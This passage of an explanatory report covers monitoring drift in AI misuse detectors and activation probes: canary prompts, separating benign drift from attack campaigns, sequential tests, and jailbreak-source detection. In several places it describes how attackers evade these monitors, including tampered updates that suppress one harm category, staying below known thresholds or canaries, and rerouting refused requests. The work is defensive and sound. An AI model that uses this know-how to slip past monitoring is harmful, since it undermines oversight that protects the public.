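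Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so a probe that counts as healthy on the benchmark could still flag 15 times as many benign prompts as before. None of Shire and Kim's 18 headline cells met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. Part of the disagreement may come from which token position the probes read. Duan's probes read only the last token, and when Shire and Kim tried the last position in the template, the AUROC of one Phase 2 probe fell by 0.048. The two studies also used different models, datasets and fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim don't explain the disagreement.

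The information that a probe needs usually survives a model update. In a sample of 42 combinations, probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This method worked on all 111 stale probes in a targeted test, where a repair had to recover half of the lost AUROC or raise AUROC above 0.70. Canary prompts are still needed after such a repair because the false-positive rate can be wrong. When Shire and Kim tried similar maps, one kind left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every Phase 1 and Phase 2 headline cell.

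Duan could also use information available before the update, such as the task, the layer and the geometry of the activations, to partly predict which probes would fail. Operators with many probes could use these predictions to decide which to check first, though Duan stresses that the predictions must not replace measurement.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings and simulated updates by adding random noise to the embeddings. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

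However, the simulation provides little evidence about real updates. The abstract describes noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but the noise applies separately to each of 896 coordinates. The noise vector's length is therefore about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, enough to rotate an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should move all logits by nearly the same amount and barely affect their order. They acknowledge in their appendix that real updates may cause different drift, and the real updates that Duan and Shire and Kim tested were much less destructive.

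### Harmful canary prompts

Benign canary prompts measure false positives. They provide only indirect evidence about the detection rate, which moved in the same direction as the false-positive rate in Shire and Kim's damaged cells. If an update lowers the scores of harmful prompts alone, benign scores stay the same while the detector misses more attacks. Operators need labelled harmful prompts to measure that loss.

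Operators also need to chart the detection rate for each category of harm separately. Suppose cyberattack prompts make up 5% of the harmful canary prompts, and an update cuts their detection rate from 80% to 40%. The overall detection rate would then fall by only two percentage points.

Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can reduce detection of one category without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. They then tested a canary check that uses 99, 71 and 47 labelled harmful prompts for three categories and raises an alarm if detection in any category falls too far. Among the 15 models with the stronger version of the attack, eight had lost at least ten percentage points of detection in the targeted category, even after a threshold re-set, and the check flagged all eight.

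This is encouraging, but the test favoured the check. Shire and Kim designed the check after they had scored the attack, and they looked at preliminary results before the final run. No attacker tried to evade it. It raised no false alarms in 603 measurements of harmless updates, but they had set its alarm threshold on those same measurements, which came from only three training runs. Its estimates of the loss were within a factor of 1.5 of the true value in only five of nine cases.

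Small categories explain some of that imprecision. With 47 prompts and a detection rate of 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is almost seven percentage points. A ten-point drop in the rate changes the verdict on only about five prompts, which is weak evidence even when operators compare each prompt's verdict with its earlier one. With 200 prompts in the category, the same drop would change about 20 verdicts.

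### Size, secrecy and age

The number of benign prompts needed depends on the target false-positive rate. If operators set a threshold to flag 1% of a sample of 1,000 benign prompts, its true false-positive rate varies by about 0.31 percentage points from one sample to another, or 31% of the target. For the same relative precision at a 0.1% target, they need about 10,000 prompts. Replaying that many once a day would add 1% to the traffic of a service that receives a million prompts a day.

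Smaller sets give rough results. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a probe threshold chosen to flag 5% of 100 benign prompts flagged between 4% and 9% of other benign prompts. To track refusals, tianpan.co recommends running fifty to a few hundred borderline prompts a day. A set of that size can reveal a large shift in the average logit, but it can't measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

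Chauvin and colleagues found that the most sensitive inputs for detecting a changed model are those for which two output tokens are almost tied, since a tiny change in the model can switch which one it outputs. By analogy, borderline prompts, which score close to the operating threshold, change verdict most easily. Operators who can read the logits don't need these prompts to notice a small change, but can use them to see quickly whether it affects decisions. Operators should chart them separately, because the share of them flagged doesn't measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

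Even a large canary set can reveal drift only on the kinds of prompt it contains. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts was 1.17 times its old value, a small enough change for the probe to count as undamaged. On XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the probe flagged 2.18 times as many prompts as before. A canary set without such prompts would have missed most of the problem. Long documents, other languages and agent sessions need their own canary prompts for the same reason.

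Operators should keep canary prompts secret because a published prompt can end up in training data, and its score may then change for reasons that don't apply to other prompts. They should also keep the prompts out of logs that developers later use for training. Test items in training data are easy to miss. Shire and Kim removed training examples whose opening prompt matched one of their test items, but 810 of the 6,400 conversations in one fine-tuning run still contained test items in later messages. Secrecy also protects against an attacker who controls an update, since one who knows the canary prompts could keep their scores stable while changing the scores of other prompts.

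The stored benign set also needs protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones and re-set the threshold, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The re-set allowed 1% of the benign set to be flagged, and the ten planted prompts accounted for all of that 1%, so the threshold rose.

Canary prompts also become less representative as users find new uses for the model and attackers find new methods. Operators can add a new batch every few months and replay the old batch alongside it for a while, comparing each batch only with its own earlier scores. They need to keep the text of the prompts, not just the scores, so they can rerun them after an update. They should also compare current scores with those from the day they set the threshold, not only with last month's. An alarm that triggers only when the false-positive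 rate doubles in a month would miss five monthly updates that each raise the rate by 30%, although together they would raise it 3.7-fold.

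## How can benign drift be told from a new attack campaign?

The flag rate alone can't separate benign drift from an attack. In the example service with 100,000 prompts a day, a campaign that adds 100 flagged prompts a day raises the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A new group of harmless users has the same effect if the detector flags 2% of their prompts and the group grows to about 5% of traffic. More days of data would make it more certain that the rate had risen, but wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

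The full histogram of scores narrows the possibilities. The harmless group sends about 5,300 prompts a day, and nearly all of them score below the operating threshold, where they may visibly change the histogram's shape. A hundred attack prompts are too few to do that. But a campaign of 5,300 prompts a day, of which the detector caught only 2%, could produce the same histogram as the harmless group. In the mixture formula, a new component adds the same scores to the total whether its prompts are benign or harmful. No statistic computed from scores alone can separate two causes that produce the same scores, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

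An operator who mistakes the attack campaign for benign drift might raise the operating threshold until the flag rate returns to 0.1%. The detector would then miss half of the attack prompts if they score like other flagged prompts.

### Evidence from outside the scores

The table shows what operators would expect to see under each cause. The entries are expectations, not measured results, and most have exceptions.

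| Evidence | Changed model or software | New benign use | Attack campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary prompts | Scores change | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same |
| Accounts behind the extra flags | As widely spread as before | Many, each with few flags | Few or linked, each with many flags |
| Wording | As varied as before | Shared topic, varied wording | Near-identical prompts or one template |
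| Timing | Sudden step at a release | Follows working hours, school terms or a product launch | Bursts, or activity around the clock |
| Position in activation space | Shifts for all kinds of prompt | Close to known benign groups | Close to known attacks, or far from every known group |

Canary prompts are the natural place to start, because unchanged scores make a fault in the model, template or serving software unlikely.

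Operators learn the most from accounts by counting how many of each account's prompts the detector flags. In the harmless group, an account that sends 50 prompts should have about one flag. If prompts are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in 20 million. A student who keeps rephrasing one question could still reach ten, so a high count justifies reading the prompts but doesn't prove an attack. An attacker can also mix in harmless prompts to make the account look ordinary.

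Counting accounts can overstate or understate how many people are behind the traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use the model, so the traffic blended with that of the keys' rightful owners. An account used to draft an application for virus research turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Operators therefore need to look for links between accounts, such as shared infrastructure, before they count them.

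Near-identical prompts suggest automation. The Bangladeshi operator's program, for example, always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. But automation is also common in legitimate business. An operator in Kenya used the same template, word for word, for fake grassroots political posts and for retail brand advertising. Harmless users also often send similar requests. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that defences which cluster similar prompts don't stop attackers who adapt to them from refining jailbreaks over many attempts.

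Timing is most useful for confirming a harmless explanation, since operators can check whether scores began rising at the same time as a product launch, a new customer's first day or the exam season. Round-the-clock activity is weaker evidence of an attack now that AI agents work overnight for ordinary companies.

The signs also tend to occur together, so several of them may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. A new business customer running a single script sends many requests from one account, uses one template and runs all night. If the script's prompts happen to score high, that customer matches three entries in the attack column, and someone has to read the prompts to find out what they are for.

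### Reading a random sample

Labeling a few prompts can answer the question in the example. If half of the 200 flagged prompts were attacks, 20 prompts drawn at random would all be benign with a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. This holds even if the prompts aren't independent of one another, because the probability comes from the random draw. It wouldn't hold for the 20 most recent flags, which might all come from one user.

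Reviewers need to sample more flagged prompts when a smaller share of them are attacks. To keep the chance of seeing only benign prompts below 5%, they need five prompts if half of the flagged prompts are attacks, 29 if a tenth are, and 299 if one in a hundred are.

An audit that finds attacks is harder to interpret, because ordinary traffic contains some too. Suppose that a tenth of the original 100 daily flags were attacks. If a campaign then raises the daily count to 200, 110 of those flags are attacks, or 55%. If the harmless group caused the rise instead, the share falls to about 5%. Operators should therefore also audit a sample of flags from the reference period. Twenty labels are enough to distinguish 5% from 55%, but too few to measure the share precisely. If nine of the 20 are attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 68%.

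Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the attacks they read, the chance of 20 benign verdicts would rise from one in a million to about one in 300. That would still be strong evidence, but some campaigns are much harder to recognise from single prompts. In several of the weapons cases Anthropic describes, users split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers sent quote requests and supplier lookups that each looked mundane. Reviewers therefore need to see an account's recent history as well as the flagged prompt.

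Finding attacks that the detector misses takes far more reading. If attacks make up 0.1% of all unflagged prompts, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. Sampling the prompts just below the operating threshold takes less work, but it can't find attacks that score like ordinary traffic.

### Tracking errors as labels arrive

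Operators who label a few prompts every day can test for a change continuously. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful only if it raises a model's average loss, such as its share of wrong answers, by more than a tolerance ε. Their test works in three steps:

1. Use labelled reference data to calculate U, an upper confidence bound on the normal average loss.
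2. As labels arrive from live traffic, update L, a lower confidence bound on the live average loss.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so operators can check it after every label. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ. The labels may also arrive late.

The experiments show that the size of a shift can be a poor predictor of its harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently did serious harm, although it is arguably the mildest to a person. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) studies the same problem and shows that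 the expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

The test for a harmful shift shows whether the detector needs repair, not whether someone is attacking the service. In the flag-rate example, suppose that the original 100 daily flags were all false positives. The harmless group then doubles the detector's errors to 200 a day, so the test would raise an alarm if the tolerance were small enough. The detector flags every attack prompt correctly, so the campaign adds no errors and the test would raise no alarm.

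However, the method accepts any bounded loss, so operators could track the share of flagged prompts that reviewers judge to be attacks. Podkopaev and Ramdas did not test this use. Suppose this share was 10% among 100 labelled reference flags, and the operators choose a tolerance of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Using Hoeffding's inequality, about 40 live labels would be enough to detect a rise to 55% in a single test. A bound that allows a check after every label would require somewhat more.

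Labels from a language model can stretch a small number of human ones. The method that Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose would estimate the share of attacks as

machine's share on unreviewed prompts + (reviewers' share − machine's share) on reviewed prompts.

For example, a language model might label 60% of 180 unreviewed flags as attacks. On 20 other flags, the model labels 13 as attacks and human reviewers label 11. The model therefore overstates the share of attacks by ten percentage points on the reviewed flags, so the corrected estimate is 50%. This correction makes the estimate right on average however poor the model's labels are, and the limit on false alarms still holds. Good labels from the model reduce the noise, which lets the monitor detect a change sooner. The experiments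 covered image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not misuse detectors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that monitoring without true labels requires assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) avoids labels by using outlier scores, which measure how unusual each observation is. It tests whether new data are substantively worse than the reference, not merely different. In misuse detection, unusual prompts may come from a new harmless group, so such a test can help decide which prompts to read but can't replace reading them.

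### Estimating errors without labels

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026) introduces RCV, a method for safety classifiers that label each exchange safe or unsafe. It needs labels in advance but not during monitoring. Small probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed misuse, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. CUSUM charts then count how often the estimates suggest a likely error. When a chart reaches its alarm threshold, people or a language model label fresh examples.

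Charting likely errors separately for passed and blocked exchanges helps distinguish attacks from benign drift. If likely errors increase among passed exchanges, the classifier is probably missing a new kind of misuse. An increase among blocked exchanges suggests that harmless users are triggering it.

The monitoring experiment used the text classifier Llama Guard 3 and simulated campaigns from ten categories of harm absent from the RCV probes' training data, with ten runs per category. The campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. RCV raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 of the roughly 7,300 exchanges since the campaign began had come from it. Every first alarm came from the chart for "safe" verdicts. In 20 further runs with added exchanges that the classifier had wrongly blocked, every first alarm came from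 the chart for "unsafe" verdicts.

RCV also raised 14 false alarms in 90 streams with no campaign. A KS monitor on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a slightly higher median share (13.4%), and raised no false alarms in the 90 streams. RCV's main benefit as a monitor is therefore that it shows the direction of the error, which KS doesn't. But it only tracks errors, so a campaign of attacks that the classifier already blocks correctly may not change either chart.

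After an alarm, the researchers retrained the probes on the newly labelled examples. Retraining met their standard for missed misuse and wrongly blocked exchanges in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, with a median of 600 labels. The retrained probes caught a larger share of misuse than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 episodes. When the researchers ran campaigns one after another and added each to the reference after a successful repair, two later campaigns raised no alarm. Examples were labelled only after an alarm, so nobody could confirm that these two campaigns had not harmed the classifier's performance.

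### Persist-3 and known sources

A test can also ask whether anything familiar explains the new prompts. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, published such a test, Persist-3, in October. It reads the hidden states of the language model under attack and compares them with those from known sources, where a source is one attack method applied to one model. The test works as follows:

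1. For each known source, reduce the activations to at most 32 numbers and measure how far the new prompt lies from the source's average, taking account of how much that source normally varies.
2. Turn each distance into a conformal p-value, here roughly the share of the source's own prompts that lie at least as far away.
3. Take −ln p as the evidence against the source, and average it over the last ten prompts. For the true source the average is about 1.
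4. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that best explains the ten prompts.
5. Raise an alarm if this smallest average is at or above an alarm threshold for three consecutive prompts.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 2.5 and the averages for three known sources are 1.1, 3.7 and 4.0. The smallest, 1.1, is below the threshold, so the prompts probably come from the first source and there is no alarm. If the averages were 3.2, 3.7 and 4.0, all three would exceed the threshold, so no known source would fit and there would be an alarm. An attacker who switches from one known method to another may briefly raise the smallest average, but after 12 new prompts the old method no longer affects the result.

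Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 on four language models with 11 attack methods, treating one method at a time as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown method at prompt 501. They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor that accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

| Result | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for unknown methods | 0.458 | 0.648 |
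| Alarms in 1,835 streams from one known method | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm rate after a switch between known methods | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Persist-3 therefore missed more than half of the new methods, and the alternative did better on both detection and false alarms. Persist-3's advantage is that its short memory makes its behaviour after a switch easier to predict. Its detection rate depended almost entirely on the new method's distance from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98), so it will usually miss a small variation on a familiar attack.

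The monitors also improved two existing defences that judge prompts one at a time. In a replay of recorded attacks, MTK alone intercepted 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW instead raised it to 49.7%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 intercepted 30.4% alone, 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW. The calculation assumes that sending a prompt for stricter review prevents the harmful answer.

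All these streams contained only attack prompts, so the experiments don't show how well Persist-3 works on mixed traffic. After an alarm, the combined system sends every later prompt for review, which in a real service would include the harmless ones.

Operators could also use known benign groups, such as programmers, novelists and students, as the sources. An alarm would then mean that none of these groups explains the prompts. This use is an inference from the method, and Qian and colleagues did not test it.

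Mixed traffic would be a problem for Persist-3, because it tests whether one source explains all ten prompts. Suppose half of the prompts come from programmers and half from novelists, and each prompt gives evidence of 1 against its own group and 5 against the other. Both averages are then 3, so the monitor would raise an alarm at a threshold of 2.5 even though every prompt is ordinary. Operators could avoid this by running the test separately on each account. SR-DKW may suit mixed traffic better, because it combines the sources for each prompt before adding up evidence over time.

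Including both benign groups and known attacks as sources would help sort the extra flags. If the flags fit a benign group that has recently grown, benign drift is likely. If they fit a known attack, operators can respond as they did before. Flags that fit neither could come from a new attack or a new kind of customer, so these are the ones to audit first.

### Comparing whole batches of hidden states

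*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) describes a test that compares a model's hidden states on a batch of live prompts with those on an attack-free reference. The test produces an anomaly score and identifies the activation features that differ most. Operators could use those features to find and read the prompts responsible for an alarm. On a collection of jailbreaks for a Llama 3 model, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

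The jailbreaks formed two groups, one of direct requests and one of requests embedded in elaborate instructions. The features that separated them varied almost independently of each other, and the same two groups appeared in benign data. This limits what we can infer from position in activation space. A rise in prompts with elaborate instructions could come from jailbreaks or from companies starting to give their agents longer instructions.

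### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* provides evidence on how fast attacks change in practice. The dataset contains 19,650 benign queries and 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. The dates are partly reconstructed, since the researchers used the popularity of jailbreaks on a public website to simulate when users would adopt them. The detectors in the paper read prompt text rather than model activations.

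A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts lowered the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. This self-training works if attacks change gradually, because the detector still recognises most of each week's new jailbreaks. It fails with a completely new attack, because the detector labels the attack as benign and is then trained on that label. Operators who retrain weekly must also rescore the reference and canary prompts every week.

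For completely new attacks, the researchers built a second method, active monitoring, which needs no labelled training data. It separates the suspected jailbreak template from the question inside the prompt, combines the template with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. If the model answers, the template is a jailbreak. An unusual but harmless template should not make it do so.

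Active monitoring tests what a prompt does instead of how it scores, which makes it useful for telling a new attack from benign drift. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2%, but it identified some new kinds of attack that the self-trained detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to bring possible threats to human analysts. In the example, operators could run it on just the 200 flagged prompts a day. It only looks for general-purpose jailbreaks in single prompts, so it has no template to test when someone asks for harmful help directly or spreads the request over several sessions.

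### How Anthropic found real campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic learned of two through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. It credits "internal detections" for two more and its own investigations for the other five. Account metadata and signs of irregular activity helped it find the networks of accounts that copied Claude's abilities into other models.

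In one biological case, a classifier provided the first lead. In May 2026 it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Reviewers noticed that the work would take place at a military research institute, and the investigation that followed uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude. A single blocked request like this would be hard to notice on a chart that normally shows 100 flags a day. For the most dangerous topics, operators therefore need to review individual flags as well as monitor the totals.

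The same case shows why a fall in flags can be misleading. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and changed the software so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models instead. Claude's classifiers would then receive fewer such requests, even though the platform was still running and one of its users was still getting Claude's help with editing the chikungunya research.

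Some campaigns might never raise a misuse score. Anthropic says that people affiliated with Alibaba sent up to three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training other models. Much of this traffic was ordinary software engineering and similar tasks. A probe for cyberattacks would probably score it like the work of a large new coding customer. A drift monitor might detect the change, but the change would look benign from the scores alone, so the fraudulent accounts were better evidence of the campaign.

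The September report does not mention score-drift monitoring or activation probes, but "internal detections" could include both, so Anthropic may still use them. Developers have published a lot about how their probes work, but they have not disclosed whether they monitor the scores for drift, which reference samples and alarm thresholds they use, how many false alarms they get, or whether a drift alarm has ever led them to a real campaign. They have a reason to keep some of this secret, since an attacker who knew an alarm threshold could try to stay below it.
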